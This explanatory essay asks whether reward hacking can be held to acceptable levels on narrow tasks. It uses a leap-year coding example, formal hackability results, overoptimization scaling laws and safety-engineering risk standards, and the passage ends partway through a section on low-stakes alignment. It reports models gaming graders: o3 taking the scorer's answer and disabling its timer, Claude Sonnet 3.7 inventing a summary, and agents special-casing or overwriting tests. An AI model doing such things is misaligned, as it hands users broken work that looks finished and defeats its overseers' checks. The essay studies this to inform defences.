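# Can reward hacking be kept to acceptable levels on narrow tasks?

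## What reward hacking is, and what makes a task narrow

Reward hacking is when an AI system earns a high score without achieving the purpose the score stands for. The term comes from reinforcement learning, which trains software by scoring what it does, and researchers now apply it to language models in use as well as to systems in training. It is also called specification gaming, which Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) defined in *Specification gaming* as "behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". Their everyday example was a student who gets the marks by copying the homework, without learning anything.

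Anyone who uses an AI system for a limited job, such as repairing code, cooling a building or ranking a feed, has to ask whether reward hacking will stay rare enough and harmless enough to accept. A small programming job can introduce most of the terms needed to discuss this question.

### One function and four tests

Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent (a language model that can read files, write code and run it) for a function that takes a year and returns whether it is a leap year. The test file checks four years: 2023 (no), 2024 (yes), 1900 (no) and 2000 (yes). The intended goal is a function that is right for every year. The proxy, the measurable score that stands in for that goal, is whether all four tests pass. The test file is the grader because it produces the score.

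| | What the agent does | Tests passed | What the programmer gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest fix | Codes the calendar rule: every fourth year, except century years that 400 does not divide | 4 of 4 | A working function |
| Honest failure | Codes part of the rule, fails the 1900 check and reports the failure | 3 of 4 | An incomplete function and a true account of what is missing |
| Hack | Answers "yes" for 2000 and 2024 and "no" for every other year | 4 of 4 | A broken function that looks finished |

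Under the proxy, the hack scores as high as the honest fix and higher than the honest failure, even though the honest failure is more useful to the programmer than the hack.

The gap is the difference between how well a system does on the proxy and how well it serves the intended goal. Here, the hack passes every test but is right for only 77 of the 100 years from 2001 to 2100, because it misses 23 of the 24 leap years, all but 2024. Even that figure overstates how well the hack works, since a function that always answered "no" would be right for 76. A held-out test is a check of the same requirement that the agent never sees while it works. One that used 2028 as its input would expose the gap.

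On some tasks, an honest agent can only fail. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) describes a set-up much like this one, with a function to write and a test file that the agent must leave alone, except that some of the test files expect two different outputs for the same input. No correct function can pass these tests, but a hack can, such as a function that counts how often the grader has called it and changes its answer the second time. To find hacks, the researchers used a judge model, a language model that reads a record of the agent's work and labels it as hacking or not. Under its instructions, code is a hack if its purpose is to pass the tests "by means other than a correct general implementation", for example by treating the tested inputs specially or tampering with the tests. Developers can also ask for honest failure directly.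 One instruction in *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) tells the model to stop when it meets a flawed test, identify it and explain why it is wrong.

### Training against a grader

Reinforcement learning is training that makes behaviour more likely when a grader scores it highly. The system attempts a task, usually many times, and the grader scores each attempt with a number. The training procedure then adjusts the system's internal parameters to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely, and the cycle repeats. The procedure doesn't check why an attempt scored well. If honest attempts at the leap-year function mostly fail the 1900 check, and one attempt passes by listing the expected answers, training makes the system more likely to list the answers.

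Reward hacking is a case of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart: once a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Team, applies the law to coding agents. It argues that any grader developers can build is only a proxy for what people want, so optimising against it for long enough inevitably leads to reward hacking. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* began the mathematical work on when a proxy is safe to optimise. The Qwen Team's argument doesn't establish how often the hacking happens or how much harm it does, which the owner of a particular task needs to know.

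Programs grade tasks whose answers a machine can check. The Qwen Team builds its graders from past fixes to software on GitHub. Each fix comes with corrected code and tests, and the grader must fail the code from before the fix and pass the code from after it. A grader that meets this requirement can still be flawed. In tasks of this kind, some tests check functions that the instructions never mention, and some treat a typo in the original code as the correct output.

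Developers often train a reward model to score qualities that no program can check, such as whether a reply is helpful. People rate or compare a sample of outputs, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and its predictions become the score. This approach is attractive because, as Krakovna and colleagues explain, people often find it easier to recognise a good outcome than to specify one. But people can judge only what they see. In one experiment, a simulated robot hand that was meant to learn to grasp an object instead learned to hover between the object and the camera, which fooled the human evaluator.

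*The Verification Horizon* describes choosing a grader as a trade-off. Tests are cheap and fairly hard to fool, but they check only a small part of what people want. Language models acting as judges are also cheap and cover more, but a stronger model can learn to exploit them. Expert reviewers are hard to fool and cover much of what people want, but nobody can afford enough of them.

### Faults in the score, exploitation and plain mistakes

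Misspecification is a fault in the score, a mismatch between the proxy and the intended goal. It exists whether or not any system exploits it, so the four-line test file is misspecified from the moment the programmer saves it. Reward hacking is the exploitation of such a fault. Incompetence is different because the score still agrees with the goal. For example, an agent that wrongly treats every fourth year as a leap year writes bad code, fails the 1900 check and correctly gets a low score.

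If the 1900 check were deleted, the same bad code would pass every test without anyone exploiting anything. The Qwen Team counts both this kind of case and reward hacking as false positives, meaning wrong solutions that pass, but it separates passive defects in the tests from active attempts to get around them.

It can be hard to tell whether a model is reward hacking or has forgotten an instruction. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, set a task that allowed only a few operations from a programming library. Models often used forbidden operations, and the imperfect scorer often failed to catch them. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) leaves that task out of part of its analysis because the testers could not tell which explanation was correct. The 2025 guidance on cheating in evaluations from NIST, the US standards agency, avoids this difficulty. It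 judges whether a measurement is valid by whether the solution violated the evaluator's intent, regardless of what the model intended. That rule is sensible for counting cases but less helpful to a developer choosing a remedy, because an agent that forgets instructions needs a different fix from one that games the scorer.

### A boat race and a set of X-rays

The best-known early case comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game in which players earn points by hitting targets along the route. In 2016 OpenAI trained an agent to play it by reinforcement learning. The researchers wanted the agent to finish the race quickly and assumed that its points would reflect this. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) reports that the agent instead found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a circle and repeatedly knock over three targets just as they reappeared. Despite catching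 fire and crashing into other boats, it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

The boat-racing agent could not have known better, as METR points out, because it had no general knowledge of what a boat race is for. Language models do have such knowledge. After o3, an OpenAI model, had planned a hack on one METR task, the testers asked it ten times whether the plan adhered to the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. Ignorance therefore does not explain the hack o3 planned on that task, and a clearer statement of the goal may not be enough to prevent others like it. On some other tasks, however, o3 reliably answered that its hacks were what the user wanted.

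The fault can also arise without reinforcement learning. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used ordinary supervised training, in which a network learns from examples labelled with the answers. They pooled chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34.2 percent of scans were labelled as pneumonia, and the National Institutes of Health, where 1.2 percent were. On new scans from the same two institutions, the network reached an AUC of 0.931. (AUC is the chance that the network ranks a random scan with pneumonia above a random scan without it, so 0.5 is guessing.) On scans from Indiana, which were not used in training, it reached 0.815. Ranking the pooled scans by their hospital's pneumonia rate alone gave an AUC of 0.861.

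A separate network could identify the hospital from the image almost without error, helped by a metal marker that technicians place in the corner of the picture. This shows only that the pneumonia network could have used the hospital as a cue. Zech and colleagues found better evidence that it did by building training sets with the same overall share of pneumonia and changing only how the cases were divided between the two hospitals. With an even split, the network scored 0.739 on familiar hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. With nearly all the cases at Mount Sinai, it scored 0.899 on familiar hospitals and 0.641 in Indiana. Indiana supplied only 39 pneumonia cases, so the scores there are imprecise, but it is hard to see what other than reliance on the hospital would raise the first score while lowering the second.

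*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gave the wider family of such failures its name. It defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to harder conditions. Whether to call the X-ray case reward hacking is partly a choice of terminology, since the network never received a reward. But as in reward hacking, the proxy (accuracy on familiar hospitals) diverged from the goal (finding pneumonia) under training.

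### Hacking in training and hacking in use

Some authors use "reward hacking" only for what happens during training. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) follows this usage and applies "specification gaming" to systems in use. It counts an action as specification gaming if the developers or users did not intend it and it scores highly on some evaluation function. METR uses "reward hacking" for both, but notes that a model under evaluation receives no reward. METR's interpretation is that the model learned to cheat in training and continues to do so during evaluation.

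That reading is plausible, but it isn't the only one. *Confusion around the term reward hacking*, a post on the forum LessWrong, separates exploiting a faulty training reward from "task gaming", or cheating on a task that someone has set in words, and shows that each can occur without the other. A faulty training reward can produce flattery even where there is no test to cheat on. Conversely, training a model on documents about reward hacking can make it cheat without any faulty reward. The distinction matters most for remedies, because fixing the training reward will not remove a habit that came from somewhere else. It matters less for judging harm on a job, because the programmer with the broken leap-year function has the same problem however the agent learned the trick. The broad sense of "reward hacking", with "specification gaming" as a synonym, covers that problem either way.

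### What makes a task narrow

A narrow task has bounded inputs, bounded actions and checkable success. Inputs are bounded if someone can say in advance what kind of material the system will meet, such as frontal chest X-rays. Actions are bounded if the system can do only a limited set of things, such as output one probability. Success is checkable if someone can apply a stated test to the result. The test need not capture everything the owner wants, so a system may pass it without doing everything the owner wants.

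All three properties come in degrees, and the description of a job can make it look narrower than it is. The leap-year function is small, but an agent with a command line can also open the test file, edit it or search the machine for answers. When METR asked o3 for a fast piece of graphics-processor code, the model wrote a program that found the correct answer in the running scoring program, which had already computed it, and returned that answer. The program also disabled a function that the scorer needed to measure the time. The request covered only one routine, but the model could also interfere with the scorer. Whether this property holds depends more on the actions available to the model than on the wording of the request.

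A narrow task can still be hard. Go has a fixed board, a short list of legal moves and an exact rule for who wins, yet Move 37, which DeepMind's program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol, surprised human experts. The move was a triumph because AlphaGo was scored on winning, which was also what its designers wanted. Krakovna and colleagues compare it with a robot arm whose designers wanted it to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's underside. The arm flipped the red block over. Both solutions were unexpected and scored well on a narrow task, and Krakovna and colleagues concede that they have no objective way to tell the good kind from the bad.

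A narrow task can be given to a general system. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues put general language models to work on small office jobs. In the sales job, the model must log confirmed sales on the last day of the quarter. The valid sales fall short of its quota, and its emails contain invalid ones that would make up the difference. In the data-entry job, the model must complete a set of tasks from text files, one of which is empty, and it knows that its answers will get only a loose format check. In one run, Claude Sonnet 3.7, an Anthropic model, read the scoring program, saw that it checked only the format, and invented a summary of an article that did not exist. A purpose-built data-entry program could not have done this, but the model kept its general abilities on the narrow job, including the ability to read a grader and work out what it would miss.

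### Two senses of "contained"

Reward hacking on a narrow task is contained, in one sense, if it seldom happens there. The hacking rate measures this as the share of runs, sessions or messages that contain reward hacking, and it means little unless the unit is stated. If one message in a 200-message session contains reward hacking, the rate is 0.5% by message, but the whole session counts as hacked. The rate can also mislead if a model recognises that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behaves differently as a result.

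Reward hacking can also be contained in the sense that it does not spread, so a model that learned to cheat on code tests does not cheat, or do something worse, on other work. Either kind of containment can hold without the other. An agent might special-case tests every day and be trustworthy with everything else, or it might hack only one coding run in a thousand but be just as disposed to cheat when summarising a contract. Spread is hardly a concern for the boat agent and the X-ray network, because they can only steer a boat and score a scan. It matters when a general model does the narrow job, and counting hacks on that job cannot show whether the model cheats elsewhere.

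## What narrowing a task can and cannot do to the gap

Narrowing a task takes options away from the system that does it, and some of those options may be hacks. How many must go before a proxy is safe to optimise is partly a mathematical question, and Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave it an exact form. (The paper also appeared under the title *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*.)

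A policy, in their terms, is a rule that sets how likely a system is to take each action in each situation. Every policy earns an average score on the proxy and an average true reward, which measures how well it serves the intended goal. A proxy is hackable if two of the available policies, π and π′, satisfy

proxy(π′) > proxy(π) and true(π′) < true(π).

A proxy is hackable if some change from one available policy to another raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward. Otherwise it is unhackable. A proxy that gives every policy the same score is unhackable but useless for training. A proxy that ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does is also unhackable, and an owner who had one would have little to worry about. Owners would like a proxy between these two, cruder than the true reward but still unhackable.

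### Three policies and a coin toss

Suppose the agent writing the leap-year function can choose only among the honest fix, the honest failure and the hack. This time the grader checks years that the agent cannot see, and awards one point if the function gets them all right and zero otherwise. The true rewards below are invented figures for what each result is worth to the programmer.

| Policy | True reward | Proxy |
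|---|---|---|
| A: honest fix | 10 | 1 |
| B: honest failure | 6 | 0 |
| C: hack | 0 | 0 |

The proxy is unhackable on these three policies because only a switch to A raises the proxy reward, and that switch also raises the true reward. But the proxy is cruder than the true reward, since it scores both an honest failure and a hack as zero.

Now suppose the agent can act at random. If it tosses a coin and delivers the honest fix on heads and the hack on tails, it averages 5 in true reward and 0.5 on the proxy. Switching from B to the coin toss raises the proxy from 0 to 0.5 but lowers the true reward from 6 to 5, so the proxy is now hackable, even though the agent has learned nothing new. A student who gets no marks for a blank answer has the same reason to guess.

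Changing B's score fixes this only if it makes the proxy a copy of the goal. An agent that delivers A 60 percent of the time and C otherwise earns a true reward of 6, the same as B, and a proxy score of 0.6. If the grader gives B less than 0.6, an agent that delivers A slightly less often can score higher than B on the proxy while earning less true reward. If the grader gives B more than 0.6, an agent that delivers A slightly more than 60 percent of the time can raise its proxy score by switching to B, which lowers its true reward. Only a score of 0.6 avoids both problems, and it makes the proxy equal to the true reward divided by ten.

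Skalse and colleagues prove the general version for any environment with finitely many situations and actions. Over all stochastic policies, which may choose actions at random, an unhackable proxy either gives every policy the same score or ranks them all as the true reward does. The same holds if we consider only policies that score close to the maximum, or only those that are nearly free of randomness. The result applies whenever the system can shift its action probabilities a little in every direction.

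For a finite set of policies, by contrast, a useful unhackable proxy that differs from the goal exists whenever the policies do not all lie on one line. Here each policy is a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each situation. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives this condition as a slight correction to this second theorem. The condition excludes sets of only two policies, since two points always lie on one line. If the two policies differ in worth, any proxy that tells them apart ranks them either correctly or backwards.

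Choosing among ten frozen versions of a controller falls under the finite case, but training a language model probably does not, even if the model has only a few tools, because training adjusts the model's probabilities continuously. Restricting actions can still remove a particular hack, such as editing the test file, but it does not make the score safe to maximise.

Even in the finite case, the theorem guarantees only that some safe proxy exists, which may not be the one the owner has. Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which gives it eight policies. If the rooms matter equally, rewarding the robot for only the attic and bedroom is safe. Rewarding it for only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic then scores higher than cleaning both other rooms. Rewarding all three rooms equally is safe if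 the true values of the attic, bedroom and kitchen are 1, 1.5 and 2. If the kitchen's value is 3 instead, equal rewards are hackable, because cleaning the attic and bedroom scores higher than cleaning the kitchen but is worth less. So the owner has to know the true values fairly well to tell whether a simplification is safe.

### How much the impossibility result proves

Skalse and colleagues call the definition "arguably too strict". It counts a harmful switch even if no training process would ever make it. It also counts policies that do badly on the proxy but very well by the true reward, though they point out that an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to find a solution to climate change. They accept that a hackable proxy is far from guaranteed to produce hacking. The same caution applies to their most discouraging remark about narrow tasks, that a reward for a narrow task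 will always be hackable if it is treated as a proxy for everything people value, which is a more demanding standard than the owner of a cooling system usually has in mind.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a looser definition. It starts from a reference policy, which could be the system an owner already runs, and requires the proxy and the true reward to be correlated under that policy. As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates it, such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy.

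By this standard the leap-year proxy is safe, even when coin tosses are allowed. Suppose the reference agent does A, B and C equally often, for an average true reward of about 5.3. The policy that maximises the proxy always delivers the honest fix, which is worth 10. Skalse and colleagues reach a different verdict because they consider every switch that could occur during optimisation, whereas the looser definition covers only the result of complete optimisation. Real training often stops earlier, so the looser standard can miss trouble, but an owner can actually test whether a result is worse than what they have now.

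Skalse and colleagues conclude that preventing reward hacking in practice means limiting the set of possible policies or controlling the optimisation. Narrowing a task is an attempt to limit the policies. Experiments are needed to find out how far a flawed score can be optimised before reward hacking becomes unacceptable.

### How far to push an imperfect score

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how true reward changes as a language model is optimised harder against a proxy. Human ratings were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true reward. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, trained smaller reward models on those labels and then optimised language models against the smaller reward models.

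One way to optimise is best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. A larger n pushes harder. To measure the push, Gao and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the optimised model gives the same answers with the same probabilities as the starting model and grows as the two diverge. For best-of-n it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, using natural logarithms. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in true reward followed

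R(d) = d(a − bd),

where a and b depend on the grader. With a = 1 and b = 0.1, the curve runs as follows.

| Distance d | 0 | 2 | 5 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in true reward | 0 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 0 | −2.4 |

The gain peaks at d = 5 and is gone at d = 10, after which the model is worse than when it started. In general, the peak is at a/(2b) and the break-even point is at twice that distance. The coefficients here are round numbers chosen to simplify the arithmetic. Reaching d = 5 by best-of-n alone would take about 200 billion answers to each question. Gao and colleagues fitted their formula on up to 1,000 answers, and its predictions held up when they checked them on up to 60,000, where d is about 3.2.

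For reinforcement learning the curve was

R(d) = d(a − b log d),

with different values of a and b. It peaks at e^(a/b − 1) and breaks even about 2.7 times further out. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, the peak is at roughly d = 2.7 and the gain is gone at 7.4. Reinforcement learning travels much further than best-of-n for the same improvement, so an owner can't take a safe distance from one method and apply it to the other. A penalty for moving away from the starting model, a common form of regularisation, had the same effect on true reward as stopping early.

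Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in true reward to answers outside the range the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were usually better in its training data, the model may keep rewarding length well past the point where extra length helps. If the proxy were instead the true reward plus well-behaved random noise, some of the optimisation would go into selecting answers whose noise happened to be high, but true reward would keep rising.

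This limits how much restricting the inputs can help. An owner can confine a system to customer questions about refunds and train the grader on thousands of ordinary replies, but optimisation changes the replies until the grader is scoring ones unlike any in its training data. Better graders allow more optimisation before this becomes dangerous. In the experiments, b shrank smoothly as the proxy reward model grew, and more training data also helped once there were more than about 2,000 comparisons.

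The proxy score is not a reliable way to tell when performance on the actual goal has peaked. To know when to stop optimizing, the task's owner needs another measure of the goal, even if only on a sample. This is easier on a narrow task, where the owner can often run a held-out test or have an expert judge a few hundred cases.

Later work has found similar curves. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that learn from preference data without training a separate reward model, and the reinforcement-learning formula fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, treated the judgements of a 70-billion-parameter model as the truth and used proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Their revised law, designed for proxies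 trained on limited preference data, accounted for 97 to 99 percent of the variation. Both studies, like the 2022 work, used a language model for the "true" judgements, so none of these curves include the errors people make when they judge.

Deliberate manipulation of the grader is missing too. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak for it and warned that the laws might break down once models were capable of it. OpenAI's o3 has since shown this kind of behaviour by disabling a timing function in one of METR's tests. A smooth curve can reasonably predict how written answers slowly get worse under a learned grader, but I doubt it can predict much about an agent that can access the scoring program, because one discovery can take the proxy score to its maximum.

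### Roads, epidemics and insulin

Sudden changes of this kind appeared in simulators before language models could work as agents. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) built nine flawed proxy rewards across four simulated tasks: traffic control, epidemic response, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents on each proxy and scored them on the true reward, varying the size of the network and, in some tasks, the length of training, the precision of the agent's actions or the quality of its observations. The experiments are dated, since the agents were small networks with no general knowledge. But the tasks were narrow, and five of the nine proxies still led to a fall in true reward. In four of those five, true reward fell abruptly as networks grew.

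In one traffic task, the agent controlled cars joining a motorway. The goal was to keep journeys short and acceleration gentle, but the proxy measured average speed instead of journey time. Small networks merged their cars, which slowed the other traffic slightly, while larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp. This raised the average speed because the many cars already on the motorway no longer had to brake, but it left the passengers on the ramp stuck.

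The epidemic agent had only three actions: each day it could tighten social-distancing rules, loosen them or leave them alone. Its proxy reward covered health and the economy but left out political cost. Agents with larger networks tightened the rules before infections were visible. This kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low, but the researchers assumed it would be unpopular. Even a few actions can allow many policies, since three actions over a run of 200 steps allow about 10^95 different sequences.

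The insulin agent minimised a measure of health risk, while the true reward was the patient's expected cost. Larger networks lowered the risk further by giving more insulin. At $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, the extra doses cost more than they saved. Many patients would consider the lower-risk treatment better despite its higher cost. The insulin and epidemic results depend on which goal the researchers chose as the true one, so the stranded cars are much stronger evidence of harm.

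In most of the cases, the proxy and the true reward were strongly and positively correlated, even where hacking occurred, so a good correlation in early data gives the owner of a narrow system little reassurance. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy, but every detector they reported did little better than chance, or worse, on at least one task.

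Later tests on language models have not always supported the claim that more capable agents hack more. In *SpecBench* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents on long jobs, weak and strong models both passed nearly all the visible tests, but the strong models did much better on held-out tests. The gap was therefore smaller for stronger models, though no model closed it entirely. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also found less hacking in larger models, but its lowest hacking rate, for a 32-billion-parameter model with an improved reward and clean data, was still 11.9 percent on the paper's own measure. A likely reason for the difference from 2022 is that larger language models are better at the actual job as well as at raising the score, so they need the shortcut less often. This protection disappears when the job is beyond the model's ability.

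The evidence for sudden shifts has held up better. In the test environment of *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), visible hacking appeared only in models above a certain size. *Countdown-Code* (2026) trained eight off-the-shelf models by reinforcement learning, and two learned to hack. After initial supervised training, the other six learned to hack within 100 training steps. *SimHack* (2026) argues that nobody can predict the onset of hacking from the starting model alone, because it depends on the whole training recipe. Finding no hacking in a model before training it on a narrow task is therefore weak evidence that the trained model won't hack.

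### Earning trust in easier settings

Such results need not alarm an owner if hacking is discovered before it can do much damage. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect that it usually will be. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they argue that organisations will not give a system consequential decisions until it has proved reliable in less critical ones. Their example is a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it took the order literally, it might break traffic laws or steal, and its owners would immediately shut it down and redesign it.

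They cite self-driving cars as evidence. These took more than two decades to develop because safety limited how quickly each round of testing could expand. Waymo, which deployed its cars cautiously, is ahead, while Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and fell behind. They are arguing against the fear of catastrophe from advanced AI, but the argument fits narrow tasks at least as well, since a bounded job is easier to try out on a small scale.

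It works there only if the trial can expose the hack. The robot's theft is easy to see. A function that lists the expected answers looks like a success, and it will pass a trial that relies on the same tests. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves describe an awkward case, a sepsis-prediction tool from the health-software company Epic that seemed accurate in internal validation but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which revealed the answer during validation but did not help detect cases early. A trial is informative only if it measures the goal without relying on the proxy, under the conditions of real use.

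Someone must also be able to trace harm to the system and have a reason to act on it. Car crashes meet that condition, but Narayanan and Kapoor concede that social media feeds do not, because researchers still dispute what harm the ranking algorithms cause. They judge that market forces were arguably insufficient there and regulators slow. Finally, the system in use must be the one that proved reliable, because its record is weak evidence about a retrained successor if hacking can appear within 100 training steps.

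### One loophole after another

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI alignment, named the pessimistic argument in the Arbital article *Nearest unblocked strategy*. He imagines a system whose best plan by its own criterion is undesirable, so its designers add a penalty that covers it. The next-best plan is then likely to be the most similar one that escapes the penalty. For example, a system told to make people happy but forbidden to give them heroin looks for another drug with much the same effect. Each patch seems to work until the system's options widen again and it finds another similar plan.

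The argument depends on three stated conditions, which a narrow task can fail to meet: the system is searching for whatever satisfies its criterion, the domain is so rich that nobody can list all the neighbours of a bad plan, and the designers lack an exact way to identify what they want. *Nearest unblocked strategy* gives noughts and crosses as an exception, since anyone can check every square for a substitute for the centre. Chess has far too many positions for that, but its rules define exactly which final positions are wins, so its programmers don't need an endless series of patches.

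*From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) trained two small language models on programming problems where they could tamper with the tests. For about 10 steps, the models rewrote the tests in ways that failed. They then went back to solving the problems honestly until about step 25, when they found a hack that worked, which was to replace the tests with print statements that could not fail. Both models repeated this pattern across five random starts. The result shows that honest behaviour after a failed hack can be temporary, but it isn't a full test of Yudkowsky's claim because nobody had patched anything between the two attempts.

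He suggests listing what a system may do instead of adding to a list of what it may not. This is often practical on a narrow task. For example, keeping the tests on a separate machine, out of the agent's reach, prevents every way of rewriting them, whereas forbidding one way leaves others open. But a single permitted action can cover many behaviors. "Write a function" covers every program the agent could write, including those that special-case the visible inputs, and no one can list the acceptable programs in advance.

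The remaining precondition is a problem when the task is ranking a feed. The system can only order posts, so it has no scoring program to tamper with and no forbidden tool to use. But nobody can define which orderings serve the reader as exactly as the rules of chess define a win. If the owner penalises clickbait headlines, the ranking can shift to posts that hold attention in some other way, and all of those orderings are permitted.

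## Setting an acceptable rate and the evidence needed to show it

Narrowing a task seldom eliminates reward hacking, so the task's owner has to decide how much to tolerate. That depends on how much harm a hack could do as well as how often hacks occur. One hacked session in fifty might be a nuisance in a tool that drafts internal scripts but a disaster in one that sets insulin doses.

### From a rate to an amount of harm

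The expected harm over some period is

harm = V × r × u × c,

where V is the number of sessions, r is the share of sessions that contain a hack, u is the share of those hacks that nobody detects in time, and c is the average cost of an undetected case.

Suppose a company runs 10,000 coding sessions a month and 2 percent of them contain a severe hack, such as a function that only looks finished. If review catches 90 percent of those 200 cases, 20 remain undetected. If each of these costs $500 to find and repair later, the expected harm is $10,000 a month, which the company can compare with what the agent saves. These figures are invented, but a company could estimate its rate of severe hacks from records of real coding sessions or from a forecast made before release.

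The catch rate is often the least certain of the four numbers. If the company plants 100 known hacks and its reviewers find 90, the true catch rate is probably between 83 and 94 percent, so the number of undetected cases could be from 11 to 35. Planted hacks may also be easier to spot than hacks that training has favoured because they got past a grader.

Multiplying by an average cost makes sense when losses add up and the company can afford the total, but much less so when a single case can do irreversible damage, such as deleting the only copy of a customer's records. Suppose one undetected case in 1,000 does such damage. With 20 undetected cases a month, the company should expect 0.24 irreversible cases a year, or about a 21 percent chance of at least one.

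If every undetected case were irreversible, and the company would accept a 1 percent chance of one in a year, the hacking rate would have to be below about 1 in 1.2 million sessions. That is 24,000 times lower than the original 2 percent, though the agent, work and review are the same.

### Limits from safety engineering

Engineers have long had to set limits of this kind. Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to reduce risks "so far as reasonably practicable". For sites where major accidents are possible, the regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), uses the phrase "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), as its *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* explains. In a ruling that HSE quotes, a court described the test as weighing the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. An employer can refuse a precaution only if that sacrifice is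 grossly out of proportion to the risk. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions* adds that the employer should first deduct from the sacrifice whatever the precaution saves.

Suppose an extra set of held-out tests would catch half of the company's 20 undetected cases, preventing $5,000 of harm a month. The tests cost $8,000 a month to maintain but save $2,000 in debugging, so their net cost is $6,000. They would fail an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, but under ALARP the company would probably have to adopt them, because $6,000 is not grossly more than $5,000. The limit also tightens whenever someone invents a cheaper precaution, so a hacking rate that was acceptable last year may not be acceptable now. ALARP's drawback is that it gives testers no fixed number to check.

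IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, does give numbers. It covers safety functions, such as shutting down an overheating boiler. According to Rausand's *System Reliability Theory*, the standard specifies both what a safety function must do and how likely it must be to do it satisfactorily. It groups these probabilities into four safety integrity levels (SILs).

| Level | Needed once a year or less: chance of failing when needed | Needed more often: dangerous failures per hour |
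|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The two approaches are used together in practice. Ladkin (2008) reports that HSE judges safety-critical systems against the standard when deciding whether they satisfy ALARP.

In the coding example, the safety function is the review. It misses 10 percent of severe hacks, which would fall just short of SIL 1 even if hacks occurred only once a year. They occur about seven times a day, so the hourly column applies. Twenty undetected cases a month is about 0.027 an hour, or about 2,700 times the upper limit for SIL 1. If the hacks only waste programmers' time, the company has no reason to meet a standard written to protect people from injury. But if the same agent wrote software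 for infusion pumps, a review that caught nine in ten hacks would be a very weak safeguard.

The standard also includes a grid that classifies risks by how often a failure happens and how bad it is. Twenty undetected cases a month fall in the most frequent category, where a failure that could kill someone is unacceptable in any circumstances. In that category, even a failure that could cause only minor injuries is tolerable only if reducing the risk further is impracticable or grossly expensive. A failure that could kill one person is acceptable without further risk reduction only if it happens less than once in a million years.

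An owner can also compare the agent with the person or program it replaces. Programmers also write functions that merely satisfy the tests. If the company's contractors left 30 such functions a month in the same amount of work, an agent that leaves 20 is an improvement. The comparison is fair only if the company looks equally hard for faults in both and counts total harm as well as the rate. An agent that halves the rate but does five times the work leaves two and a half times as many faults. Its faults may also be more alike than those of a dozen contractors, so one unnoticed trick can appear in every project. Doing better than the contractors doesn't make the result acceptable if their work was already causing too much harm.

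### When later training can correct the errors

A company might tolerate a fairly high rate if it could correct hacks before they added up to much harm. *Low-stakes alignment* (2021), by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, makes this idea precise. A situation is low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions, and only average behaviour matters, over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. When the work changes, the system may do badly for a while, but it improves as it is retrained on the new decisions, and its mistakes in the meantime do little harm. The system must also be unable to corrupt its own training quickly or to seize resources from the people in charge.

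Let ρ be the most that one decision can cost, T the total number of decisions, and k the delay, measured in decisions, before the system has learned from a given one. Christiano's target is for the total loss, compared with a system that faithfully serves its users, to be at most of the order of

ρ × k × √T.

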